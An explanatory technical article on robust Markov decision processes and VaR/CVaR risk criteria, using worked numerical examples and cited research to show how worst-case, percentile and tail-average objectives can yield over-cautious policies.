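# Robust Markov decision processes and CVaR criteria: why worst-case and tail-risk objectives can produce over-cautious policies

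## What do "worst case", "percentile" and "average of the worst outcomes" refer to?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of making a series of decisions in a world that changes partly at random. It consists of states, actions, rewards, and transition probabilities, which are the chances of moving to each possible next state after an action. In a medical MDP, the states might be a patient's possible health conditions and the actions the available treatments. Researchers also use MDPs to plan for robots, inventories and electricity grids. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from experience, uses the same model.

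A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the simplest kind the choice depends only on the current state, while the most general kind may use everything that has happened so far. One run of a policy produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The return of the run is their total, usually with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

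The return is a random variable, as Grand-Clément (2026) emphasizes in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. The same policy can produce a high return in one run and a low return in another. The standard aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the runs the policy could produce.

There are two common reasons to use an objective other than average return. The first is that an average doesn't show how bad the bad runs are, which leads to risk criteria such as the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. The second is that an average is only as reliable as the transition probabilities used to calculate it, which in practice are estimated from limited data. This leads to robust MDPs, where the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return under the worst model in a set of plausible ones. Both approaches can produce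 over-cautious policies, which give up average return without adequate protection in exchange. But "worst case", "percentile" and "tail" mean different things in different papers, and a policy that looks over-cautious under one definition can look sensible under another.

### Chance and model uncertainty

Suppose a hospital knows that a drug cures nine patients in ten. Whether it will cure the next patient is a matter of chance, or aleatoric uncertainty, and knowing the cure rate more precisely would not reduce it. If the hospital has instead tried the drug on only a handful of people, the cure rate might be 90% or 40%. This is model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, and testing more patients would reduce it. The doctoral thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) organises its methods around this distinction.

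Most planning ignores both model uncertainty and the risk from chance. It maximises expected return in a nominal model, which is the single best estimate of the probabilities and rewards. A robust MDP accounts only for model uncertainty. As Rigter points out, it is still risk-neutral towards chance, because a policy's score in each candidate model is an average over runs. He considers this natural when the same policy will run many times, since good and bad luck then roughly cancel. That seems right, but the argument doesn't apply to a patient who will take a treatment only once, because there are no other runs to offset a bad result.

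### Percentiles and tail averages

A policy's return varies between runs because of chance, and its expected return varies between the models that might be correct. The same statistics can summarise either spread. Let X be any quantity we want to be large, and let the level α be the fraction of outcomes, counted from the worst, that we care about, so a smaller α means more caution.

The value at risk (VaR) at level α is the α-percentile of X. More exactly, it is the largest number that X meets or exceeds with probability at least 1 − α:

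VaR_α(X) = max { y : P(X ≥ y) ≥ 1 − α }

At α = 0.5 this is the median. At α = 0.05 it is the value of the best case among the worst 5%.

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average of the worst fraction α of cases. Writing v for the VaR at the same level, Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, give the formula

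CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) · [ P(X < v) · E(X | X < v) + (α − P(X < v)) · v ]

The first term collects every case strictly below the percentile. The second adds just enough of the cases at the percentile to bring the total up to α. Many texts use a shorter definition, the average of everything at or below the percentile. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) notes that the shorter definition is safe when the probability of landing exactly on the percentile is zero. In toy examples that probability is often positive, and the shorter definition can then be badly wrong.

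An equivalent formula needs no percentile at all:

CVaR_α(X) = max over b of [ b − E(max(b − X, 0)) / α ]

For each target b, the formula multiplies the average shortfall below b by 1/α and subtracts the result from b. CVaR is the largest value this gives over all targets. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, which is indifferent to risk. As α shrinks towards 0, CVaR approaches the worst possible value.

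Conventions vary between papers. *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik, 2020) uses the formula with the target b, but with 1 − α in place of α. A level of 0.95 there means the worst 5% of cases, which is α = 0.05 here. Chow and colleagues minimise costs, so their worst cases are the largest values instead of the smallest.

Křetínský and Meggendorfer call pure worst-case analysis of a random process "typically unreasonably pessimistic", since the worst possible run may have probability zero, like a fair coin never landing heads. VaR avoids this problem, but it does not depend on how bad the outcomes below the percentile are. If the worst 5% of cases became ten times worse, the 5% VaR would stay the same, while CVaR would change.

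### A safe action and a risky one

A choice between two actions is enough to show how the criteria differ. The safe action always gives a reward of 5. The risky action gives 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise, but the decision-maker does not know p. There are two candidate models. The good model has probability 0.9, and in it p is 0.9. The bad model has probability 0.1, and in it p is 0.4.

The risky action has an expected return of 9 under the good model and 4 under the bad one. The average over both models is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5. The worst case is 4, which is less than 5.

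Suppose α = 20%. The expected return is at least 9 with probability 0.9, which is more than the required 80%, so the 20th percentile over models is 9. For CVaR over models, the worst 20% of the probability consists of the bad model's 10%, worth 4, and another 10% from the good model, worth 9, so the average is 6.5. The shorter definition of CVaR would average everything at or below 9, which is the entire distribution, and give the ordinary mean of 8.5.

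The results differ when the worst is taken over individual runs, because each run pays either 10 or 0, not a model's average of 9 or 4. With the two models pooled, the probability that a run pays 0 is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15. The worst 20% of runs therefore consist of the 15% that pay 0 and another 5% that pay 10, so CVaR over runs is 0.05 × 10 / 0.2 = 2.5. The 20th percentile over runs (VaR) is still 10, because only 15% of runs pay 0 and VaR does not include payoffs below the percentile.

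| Criterion (α = 20% where it applies) | Safe action | Risky action | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over models and runs | 5 | 8.5 | Risky |
| Expected return under the worst model | 5 | 4 | Safe |
| Percentile of expected return over models | 5 | 9 | Risky |
| CVaR of expected return over models | 5 | 6.5 | Risky |
| Percentile of return over runs | 5 | 10 | Risky |
| CVaR of return over runs | 5 | 2.5 | Safe |
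| Worst single run | 5 | 0 | Safe |

The two CVaR rows use the same statistic at the same level on the same problem, but they lead to opposite actions. The risky action becomes the better one once α exceeds 12.5% with CVaR over models, but only once α exceeds 30% with CVaR over runs.

The example also shows that a percentile can fail to reflect how bad the worst model is. If the bad model were much worse, with p equal to 0, the percentile over models would still be 9, but CVaR over models would drop from 6.5 to 4.5, and the safe action would be better by that measure. Lobo and colleagues make the same criticism of percentile objectives in general, which can lead to overly optimistic policies when the tail is heavy. Percentile methods therefore don't guarantee caution, although most complaints about them are that they are too cautious.

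### Worst of what?

The literature contains every row of that table, often under overlapping names, and "percentile" is the clearest example. The percentile criterion usually means the VaR of expected return over models, a usage that goes back to Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*. The goal is to find a policy and a lower bound on its expected return that holds with high confidence. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) gives 0.05 as a common choice for the permitted probability that the bound fails. But Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, maximise a percentile of the reward accumulated over a run, which varies by chance even when the model is known with certainty.

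CVaR can likewise be taken over runs or over environments. Chow and colleagues apply it to the total discounted cost of a run. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (2022) applies it to a set of possible environments, each scored by its return, as a softer substitute for the worst case. At α = 1 that objective is the average over the environments, and as α goes to 0 it becomes the worst-case objective.

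In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) treat the transition probabilities as random and separate variation between runs from uncertainty about the model. Their objective takes the expectation over runs for each model, then applies a risk measure ρ over the models.

- Risk over models: ρ [ E (return | model) ]
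- Risk over runs, with a single known model: ρ [ return ]

In the first line, setting ρ to the minimum gives the robust MDP, setting it to VaR gives the percentile criterion, and setting it to the mean gives the average over models. The second line does not average over runs before applying ρ. The averaging in the first line turns payoffs of 10 and 0 into expected returns of 9 and 4, which accounts for the whole difference between 2.5 and 6.5.

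The same distinction applies beyond CVaR. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes it with a utility function U, under which each extra unit of return adds less utility. Aversion to chance means averaging U(return) over runs and models, while aversion to model uncertainty means applying U to each model's expected return and then averaging over models. With the paper's exponential utility and a fairly strong aversion (U(x) = −2e^(−x/2)), the risky action is worth as much as a guaranteed return of 3.7 by the first method and 7.5 by the second. The safe action returns 5, so switching from the first method to the second again changes the recommendation from the safe action to the risky one.

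Some objectives cover both chance and model uncertainty. *SENTINEL* (2021) defines a separate risk measure for each and composes them. Rigter instead applies CVaR to the return in an MDP whose state includes the decision-maker's current beliefs about the model, so a bad result counts against a policy whether model uncertainty or chance caused it. The 2.5 in the table also pools the two. A gamble known to succeed 85% of the time would score 2.5 as well, so in a one-step problem one cannot tell from the figure how much of the risk comes from model uncertainty.

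Whether to apply the caution to individual outcomes or to models depends mostly on how often the decision-maker will face the choice. Someone who takes the risky action a thousand times, with the same unknown p throughout, will average close to 9 or close to 4 per attempt, because repetition averages out luck but not the error from a wrong model. The 20% CVaR of that long-run average approaches 6.5, the figure for CVaR over models. For someone who takes the action once, the 20% CVaR is 2.5.

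### Three tests of over-caution

Calling a policy too cautious can mean three separate things, and the evidence for each looks different.

The plainest case of over-caution is domination, where another policy does at least as well on the protection sought and better on average. If the example also had an action that returned 5 under the bad model and 7 under the good one, its worst-case expected return would be 5, the same as the safe action's. Someone who looked only at the worst model would have no reason to prefer either. But the new action's average would be 6.8, so choosing the safe action would lower the average return by 1.8 without improving the worst case. This happens in real planning problems too. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) shows that several policies can share the optimal CVaR in the same MDP. Its algorithm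 finds the policy with the lowest expected cost among those policies, and on four test domains it lowered expected cost compared with the previous leading algorithm without worsening CVaR. Lobo and colleagues attribute some of the needless pessimism of percentile policies to the same problem, because the percentile does not separate tied policies by their averages.

A second sign of over-caution is that a method provides more confidence than was requested. Suppose the decision-maker in the example wants a guarantee on expected return that holds with 80% confidence. The good model has probability 0.9, so an uncertainty set containing only that model is enough, and the risky action has a guarantee of 9. Adding the bad model raises the coverage to 100% but lowers the risky action's guarantee to 4, so the decision-maker chooses the safe action and gives up 3.5 of average return for the extra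 confidence. If the requirement were 95%, including the bad model would be correct.

Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, measured this kind of excess. They simulated 200 datasets from a small problem with one action and five possible next states, built uncertainty sets for 95% confidence in several ways, and counted how often the resulting lower bound on the return was too high. A method with exactly 95% confidence would fail in this way about 5% of the time. The sets built as standard confidence regions failed 0% of the time, and those built with their own method failed 5% of the time. They attribute the difference to the fact that a confidence region protects the estimate for every policy and every way of valuing the next states at once, while the decision-maker needs protection only for the chosen policy. On two fuller MDPs even their own method never failed, which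 they took as a sign that it was still too conservative.

A failure rate of zero does not by itself prove lost return, because a loose bound lowers return only when a planner uses it to rank policies. The five-state problem has only one action, so a loose bound there could not have changed any decision. When a planner does rank policies by such bounds, the size of the set matters. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that larger sets give more conservative robust policies.

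The remaining complaint is that a small gain in protection can require a large loss on average. Under the worst-model criterion, moving from the risky action to the safe one raises the worst expected return from 4 to 5 but lowers the average from 8.5 to 5. Rigter describes this as the known shortcoming of robust optimisation, which can sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to improve a highly unlikely one. Still, he opens his thesis with a case where many people would give up some performance for protection. An aggressive medical treatment gives most patients the best result but seriously harms a few, so a gentler one that is slightly worse for most may be preferable.

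Only this last complaint depends on how much someone values protection. Lobo and colleagues represent that value with a weight λ on the CVaR over models and 1 − λ on the average, and leave λ to the decision-maker. In the example, with α at 10%, the CVaR over models is the bad model's 4, so the risky action scores 8.5 − 4.5λ, while the safe action scores 5 whatever λ is. The safe action is better only for someone who sets λ above 7/9, or about 0.78, and no calculation can show that this preference is wrong.

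Claims of domination and excess confidence don't require such a weight, but they do require specifying the kind of protection sought. If it is the 20th percentile of expected return over models, the risky action is better than the safe one on both protection (9 against 5) and average return (8.5 against 5), so taking the safe action is a mistake. If it is the 20% CVaR over runs, the safe action gives better protection (5 against 2.5), so it is not dominated.

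## What does a robust MDP optimise, and how can it be too cautious?

A robust MDP works like a game with two moves. The decision-maker chooses a policy π. An opponent who has seen the policy then chooses, from the uncertainty set 𝒫, the model P that makes its expected return as low as possible. Writing R(π, P) for the expected return of policy π under model P, the problem is

max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) ]

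A robust MDP optimises a policy's lowest expected return across all the models in the set. The chosen policy has the highest such minimum, and its expected return is guaranteed to be at least that high whichever model in the set is true. Researchers describe the minimum as the choice of an adversary, or nature, though most applications have no actual opponent. The adversary's model stays fixed for the whole run, while the policy may react to events along the way.

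Grand-Clément traces robust MDPs back to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. White and Eldeib studied MDPs with imprecise transition probabilities in 1994, and Bagnell, Ng and Schneider followed with a technical report in 2001. Most later work builds on two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, which use a variant of ordinary dynamic programming to solve the problem for a convenient class of uncertainty sets. In a 2010 working paper titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem took the worst case over a confidence region estimated from an observed history.

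Much of the excess caution in robust MDPs comes from the shape of the uncertainty set, which is chosen to make the problem solvable. This excess would be there even if the decision-maker fully endorsed worst-case thinking.

### Why the general problem is hard

Dynamic programming solves an ordinary MDP one state at a time. It gives each state a value, the expected return from that state onwards, and picks the best action in each state given the values of the possible next states. This works because the choice of action in one state doesn't restrict the choice in another. In a robust MDP, the adversary may not be able to choose separately for each state, because the model that is worst for one state can be good for another.

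Grand-Clément gives an example with two possible starting states and a single unknown probability p, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Only the first reward counts. In state A, the better action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − p. In state B, the decision-maker can decline a bet and get 0, or accept it and win 1 with probability p and lose 1 otherwise.

If the run always starts in B, the worst case is p = 0, the bet is sure to lose, and declining is best. Now suppose the run starts in A or B with equal probability. Someone who always declines in B has a guarantee of 0, because p = 1 wipes out the income from A. Someone who accepts the bet half of the time does better, with an expected return of

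½ · (1 − p) + ½ · ½ · (2p − 1) = ¼

whatever p is. The bet is a hedge, since it does well exactly when A does badly. So the right action in B depends on the chance that the run could have started in A, even though A has no effect on anything that happens after a start in B. A method that settles each state separately can't find this policy.

In general, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently on every problem. Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from earlier work by Goh and coauthors, uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a map of n towns and one-way roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. In the corresponding robust MDP, each town is a state with only one action, and the reward is 1 in the home town and 0 elsewhere. The uncertainty set contains all transition probabilities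 that use only existing roads and sum to 1 into each town as well as out of it.

The adversary wants to keep the traveller away from home for as long as possible. The condition on incoming probabilities limits the average time between visits home to n steps, so the return can't fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ). The adversary reaches this bound only if the traveller comes home after exactly n steps every time, which requires a round trip through every town. A fast way to compute the worst-case return would therefore also be a fast way to solve the puzzle. The problem is hard because the condition on incoming probabilities makes the adversary's choice of roads out of each town depend on its choices for all the others.

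### Rectangular sets and the robust Bellman update

In a rectangular set, the adversary picks from the permitted probabilities for each state without regard to what it picks in other states. If the set is sa-rectangular, the adversary also picks separately for each action. If the set is s-rectangular, it may link the probabilities of different actions within the same state. The name comes from rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, where a point's horizontal position doesn't limit its vertical position.

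Grand-Clément explains why rectangularity restores dynamic programming. When the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP with the same states. Its actions are the permitted probabilities, and its rewards are the decision-maker's rewards with the sign reversed. Rectangularity lets the adversary choose separately in each state, as a planner in an ordinary MDP does, so the usual methods apply.

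To find the best policy in the sa-rectangular case, a planner starts with any guess v at the values of the states and repeatedly applies the robust Bellman update:

v(s) ← max over a of [ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · ( r(s, a, s′) + γ·v(s′) ) ]

The sum runs over next states s′, and 𝒫(s, a) is the list of permitted probabilities for action a in state s. The update differs from the ordinary one only in the minimum. Each sweep through the states multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls below 1% of its starting size after 44 sweeps.

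Caution can change a decision in a single update. Suppose a state has three possible next states, with current values of 10, 6 and 0, and γ = 0.9. Action 1 gives an immediate reward of 1 and leads to the three states with estimated probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The adversary can shift up to 0.1 of probability between these states. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 and always leads to the state with value 6.

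- Action 1, nominal model: 1 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 0) = 8.02
- Action 1, worst model: 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 0) = 7.12
- Action 2: 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.40

The nominal planner chooses action 1 and the robust planner chooses action 2. The worst model moves 0.1 of probability from the best next state to the worst, which lowers the value by 0.9 × 0.1 × (10 − 0) = 0.9. The update subtracts a penalty from each action's value that grows with the uncertainty in its transition probabilities and with the gap in value between its best and worst next states.

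The penalty recurs at every step. If it were 0.9 in every state, the value of the whole run would fall by 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, ten times the one-step penalty. An uncertainty set that looks modest for each action can therefore produce a very pessimistic estimate over a long run, because the adversary makes the most harmful error the set allows at every step.

### An adversary that can change the model

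In an s-rectangular problem the update is harder, since the best policy may need to randomise. An example that Grand-Clément uses for a different purpose shows why, and how much the adversary's powers matter. A machine has two levers. One leads to a good state with a reward of 1, the other to a bad state with a reward of 0, and the machine then resets. The decision-maker doesn't know which lever is which. With γ = 0.9, a decision-maker who always pulled the good lever would get a return of 4.74.

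| What the adversary may do | Highest guaranteed return |
|---|---|
| Choose which lever is good, once, for the whole run | 4.29 |
| Choose again before every pull | 2.37 |
| Choose the result of each lever separately | 0 |

In the first row, the player pulls a lever at random, sees the result, and pulls the good lever from then on. In the second row, the adversary can swap the levers, so that information is useless and the best plan is to toss a coin before each pull. In the third row, which is the sa-rectangular version of the problem, the adversary can make both levers bad, so no plan guarantees anything. The s-rectangular version keeps the constraint that exactly one lever is good, so tossing a coin can help.

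The second row is closer to standard robust planning than it may seem. The main theorem for s-rectangular sets requires a convex set, one that contains every mixture of its models. One mixture here is a machine whose levers each work half the time. The agent has nothing to learn about that machine, and including it lowers the guarantee to 2.37 even if the adversary must stick to one model.

More generally, when a policy depends only on the current state, the adversary in a rectangular problem faces an ordinary MDP, where a fixed rule does as well as one that changes over time. An adversary that can choose a new model at every step therefore does no more damage to such a policy than one that must choose a single model at the start. In sa-rectangular and convex s-rectangular problems, a policy of this kind also achieves the highest guarantee, so the planner's best guarantee is the same whether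 the true model is fixed but unknown or changes adversarially at each step.

That may be a reasonable assumption for a machine that wears unpredictably or a market whose conditions change. But when a patient's response to a drug is unknown and stable, it means the planner ignores what the doctor would learn during treatment.

### What rectangularity costs

The same freedom does more obvious damage when one unknown quantity affects several states. Suppose a trader has a stall for two days, with umbrellas to sell on the first day and sun hats on the second. She earns 1 on the first day if it rains and 1 on the second day if it's dry. The chance of rain on any day is θ, and all she knows is that θ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Ignoring discounting, her expected total is

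θ + (1 − θ) = 1

for every possible θ. Her uncertainty about the weather makes no difference to the expected value of the stall.

A rectangular set allows any chance of success between 0.2 and 0.8 on each day, but it can't require the two chances to add up to 1. The adversary can therefore set the chance of rain to 0.2 on the first day and 0.8 on the second, which makes the worst case 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. If somebody offers to rent the stall for a sure 0.6, the robust planner accepts. The trader then gets 0.6 instead of an expected 1, which is worse under every model she considers possible.

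The trader's choice is dominated, because it gives up 0.4 on average without any added protection. Keeping the stall also has a true worst case of 1. The calculation again lets the adversary change the model between steps, with a dry climate on Monday and a wet one on Tuesday, but no single θ provides both.

The size of the mistake depends on how precisely she knows θ. If θ lies within a distance d of 0.5, the rectangular worst case is 1 − 2d, and the planner wrongly accepts any rent between that figure and 1. With d = 0.3 this range runs from 0.4 to 1, and with d = 0.05 only from 0.9 to 1. More data would therefore narrow this range, but robust methods are most attractive when data are scarce.

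The rectangular answer would be correct if the two days were instead two stalls in unrelated climates. Both chances of success could then be 0.2, and the worst case would be 0.4. That case might still be unlikely, since both estimates would have to be badly wrong at the same time, but a worst-case objective by design does not account for likelihood.

A planner who wants a better-shaped set generally has to change the algorithm too. According to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026), a 2024 result by Grand-Clément and coauthors establishes that the two rectangular forms are essentially the only ones that allow dynamic programming in general, without restrictions on the rewards. Some special structures are workable exceptions, such as models in which a few underlying factors drive all the probabilities,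 and some later objectives limit how often the adversary may act. Otherwise, the practical question is how small a rectangular set can be while still containing the true probabilities.

### Smaller rectangular sets

One way to shrink the uncertainty set is to make it s-rectangular instead of sa-rectangular. Ho and colleagues study sets in which the adversary has one budget per state for changing the probabilities and must divide it among the actions. Suppose a state has two actions, each worth 8 under the nominal model, and each loses 0.9 for every 0.1 of probability the adversary shifts. With a separate budget of 0.1 for each action, the adversary can reduce both to 7.10. If the actions share a budget of 0.1, it can reduce both only to 7.55, and the decision-maker can guarantee this value by choosing between them with a fair coin toss.

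Until recently, using such sets took a lot of computation, because each update meant solving a max-min problem with a general-purpose optimisation program. The method in the 2026 paper replaces this with a search. It guesses a value for the state and computes, for each action, the smallest change in probabilities that pulls the action's value down to the guess. If the changes together fit within the budget, the adversary can push the state's value at least that low, so the next guess is lower; otherwise it is higher. In the example, pulling both actions down to 7.55 takes a change of 0.05 for each, which uses up the budget exactly.

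Ho and colleagues prove that a sweep takes only a logarithmic factor longer than in an ordinary MDP when the size of a change is measured with the weighted 1-norm, a common measure that adds up the weighted absolute changes in the probabilities. They also timed complete solutions against CPLEX, a commercial optimiser, and the homotopy method, an older specialised technique. The times below are in seconds.

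| Problem | New method | Homotopy method | CPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10 states and 10 actions | 0.32 | 0.11 | 8.76 |
| Random, 100 states and 100 actions | 103.71 | 4,240.86 | 16,941.10 |
| Taxi (standard benchmark) | 560.31 | 31.23 | 7,869.75 |

On the largest random problem, the new method was about 41 times as fast as the homotopy method and 163 times as fast as CPLEX. But the homotopy method was faster on all fifteen standard benchmarks, and on the taxi problem it was 18 times as fast. Part of the new method's practical advantage is that it also covers other measures of change, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for which the homotopy method doesn't work.

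These running times weaken one reason for choosing the more pessimistic sa-rectangular form, which was that it was much easier to compute. Faster code doesn't make a policy less cautious, though, and it doesn't help the trader, because her two chances of success belong to different states.

In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) assume that the planner knows how each transition probability depends on a few shared parameters, but not the parameters' values. One of their examples is a Mars rover that communicates over two unreliable satellite channels. The chance of a successful transmission at each position is a known combination of the two channels' unknown reliabilities, so data from one position carry information about all the others.

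The usual approach estimates an interval for each probability separately. Schnitzer and colleagues translate all of the intervals into limits on the parameters, keep only the parameter values that satisfy every limit, and use those values to compute new, narrower intervals for the probabilities. Suppose the trader estimates from past umbrella sales that the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.8, and from a longer record of hat sales that the chance of a dry day is between 0.45 and 0.65. Taken separately, these intervals give a worst case of 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65. But if the chance of a dry day is at most 0.65, the chance of rain is at least 0.35, which raises the worst case to 0.35 + 0.45 = 0.80. She would now turn down a rent of 0.7, which she would have accepted before.

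She would still accept 0.9, although the stall is worth 1. The narrower set is still rectangular, so the adversary can use different values of θ on the first and second days. Schnitzer and colleagues accept this because solving the problem with the parameters fully linked is NP-hard in general.

To measure the gain, they simulated 100,000 runs of each benchmark problem, for which they knew the true model. They computed 99.9% confidence bounds on the performance of the policy that is optimal in that model.

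| Problem | Bounds from separate intervals | Bounds using shared parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mars rover, smallest version (probability of success) | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Aircraft, smallest version (probability of success) | 0.67 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 |
| Betting game, largest version (expected reward) | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 |

The rover result is the most striking because, with separate intervals, a robust planner could not certify any chance of success for a policy that actually succeeds about half of the time. It would rank that policy below almost any safe alternative. Computing the better bounds took 115 seconds instead of 92. The gain is smaller in the aircraft problem. There, a version of the method that needs less computation, because it keeps only a separate range for each parameter, did worse than the original intervals, with a lower bound of 0.618.

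The table shows how much of a fixed policy's performance the planner can prove. Like Petrik and Russell's bounds, it therefore doesn't measure any gain in return. Schnitzer and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they used the learned model to guide further data collection, and a slower, tighter version of their method needed up to ten times less data to reach a given guarantee.

This method depends on knowing the formulas that connect the parameters to the probabilities. If the trader's two days had different climates, the narrower set could exclude the true probabilities, and the guarantee would then fail. If the formulas are wrong, there may be no parameter values that satisfy all of the limits, though this doesn't always happen. When it does, the planner has statistical evidence against the formulas and can go back to the separate intervals.

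### When the set is right and the price is still high

Even if the uncertainty set has exactly the right shape, worst-case planning can reduce average performance by more than its protection is worth. Xu and Mannor's *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2006) was, as far as they knew, the first paper to address this tradeoff directly for MDPs. They complain that a worst-case solution can deliver "mediocre performance" under all possible parameters, depends heavily on an uncertainty set that people often choose ad hoc, and gives no special weight to the nominal model.

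Their remedy is to score each policy under both the nominal model and the worst model, then compute the curve of best trade-offs between the two scores. The decision-maker can use this curve to decide how much nominal performance to give up for protection against the worst model.

They tested this on the problem of when to replace a machine that wears out. In each period, the operator either replaces the machine at a known cost or keeps running it, in which case it may deteriorate by one level. The running cost and the uncertainty about it both rise with wear.

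| Policy | Cost under the nominal model | Cost under the worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the nominal model | 16.79 | 29.28 |
| Best for the worst model | 18.76 | 25.68 |

Going from the nominal policy to the worst-case policy raises the nominal cost by 1.97 and lowers the worst-case cost by 3.60, each a change of about 12%, so neither policy dominates the other. If these were the only two options, the worst-case policy would be better for anyone who put less than about 65% of the weight on the nominal cost and the rest on the worst-case cost. This looks like a reasonable trade-off, which some operators would accept and others wouldn't, rather than gross over-caution.

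An operator who tossed a coin at the start to choose between the two policies would have a nominal cost of about 17.78 and a worst-case cost of at most 27.48, and the intermediate policies on the curve do at least as well as such mixtures. Choosing the worst-case policy makes sense only for someone who cares about almost nothing except the worst-case cost.

Xu and Mannor then simulated each policy on the curve 300 times, drawing the running costs at random from their possible ranges. The policies weighted towards the nominal model had the lowest average cost because the draws were centred on the nominal costs. But those policies did worse on measures that penalise large costs heavily. So a risk-averse operator could benefit from some robustness even though the nominal model was correct on average.

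Only the running costs were uncertain in this experiment. The replacement cost and the chance of deterioration were known, which makes the problem much easier than the ones earlier in this section. The 12% figures are therefore little evidence of how much performance is lost to protection when transition probabilities are uncertain. Xu and Mannor show with a counterexample that their own method has difficulty in that case. The decision-maker reaches a state with a choice between a sure 5 and an option worth 8 under the nominal model and 4 under the worst one. The two models get equal weight. Someone who arrives by a route that both models allow should take the second option, which averages 6. Another route to the same state is impossible under the nominal model, so someone who arrives that way has only the worst model to consider and should take the sure 5. Because the best action depends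 on the past as well as the current state, the planner may have to keep track of whole histories, and the problem can become intractable.

### When strict worst-case planning makes sense

Optimising for the full worst case is easiest to justify when there is a real opponent. Ho and colleagues list among the applications a 2015 paper by Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann on interdicting nuclear weapons development projects. An intelligent opponent looks for the plan's weakest point, so the planner should expect roughly the worst case, and it would be a mistake to average over the opponent's possible moves as if they were random. Even so, the uncertainty set has to match what the opponent can do. The trader's rectangular worst case of 0.4 would be accurate if a rival could influence demand separately on each day, but it would be as wrong as it is for the weather if the rival could make only a single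 choice that affected the two days in opposite directions.

The other case is an irreversible loss. Xu and Mannor describe the aim of worst-case analysis as ruling out disastrous performance, which is easy to defend when the probability of disaster is small and poorly known. Suppose an action gains 5 but might cause a loss of 1,000. The best estimate of the risk is 0.1%, which gives an expected return of 5 − 1 = 4, so the nominal planner goes ahead. If the data can't exclude a risk as high as 2%, the worst-case expected return is 5 − 20 = −15, and the robust planner declines. Its refusal to count on learning is also more reasonable here than it was with the levers, where a mistake could be corrected on the next pull, because learning about the 2% risk from the disaster itself would be too late.

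However, this argument supports robust MDPs less than it seems to. If the risk were known to be exactly 0.1%, the robust planner would also take the action, and one run in a thousand would end in the loss of 1,000. A robust MDP is still risk-neutral towards chance, so it only protects against underestimating the risk of a disaster.

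## How does optimising a percentile over models differ from assuming the worst model?

A robust MDP treats only the models inside its uncertainty set as possible. But data usually make some models improbable while ruling out very few. A Bayesian planner therefore uses a posterior distribution, which gives each model a probability given the data. The standard choice for transition probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters behave like counts of past observations.

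*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Lobo, Cousins, Zick and Petrik, contains a useful example with four states. A single action leads from a starting state to one of three final states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior is Dirichlet(10, 10, 1), so the planner knows roughly as much as someone who has seen each good result ten times and the bad result once. If q is the unknown probability of the bad result, the expected return is

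0.25·(1 − q) − q = 0.25 − 1.25q

Averaged over the posterior, q is 1/21 and the return is 0.19. But the posterior gives some probability to values of q arbitrarily close to 1, so the worst-case return is −1, and it would still be −1 after another million good results. For this reason, the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls the pure worst-case criterion useless with a Dirichlet posterior.

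The planner could instead draw some models from the posterior and prepare for the worst of them, but then the amount of caution depends on the number of draws. In the example, the worst of 10 models typically has an expected return of about 0.09, the worst of 100 about −0.03, and the worst of 10,000 about −0.23. A percentile approaches a fixed value as the sample grows. The 20th percentile in the example is 0.15, the 5th is 0.08 and the 1st is −0.01.

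### A policy and a guarantee

Delage and Mannor built their criterion on such percentiles. The planner chooses a policy π and a guarantee y together:

maximise y, subject to P( R(π, P̃) ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − α

Here P̃ is a model drawn from the posterior, and R(π, P̃) is the policy's expected return in that model. As α approaches 0, the criterion approaches the worst case.

A robust MDP judges every policy by the worst model in a single set, which the planner fixes in advance. When optimising a percentile, the set depends on the policy. For any fixed policy, y is the best guarantee the planner could get by choosing a set of models with total probability 1 − α and taking the worst model in it. The best such set leaves out the models in which that policy does worst, and these differ from one policy to another.

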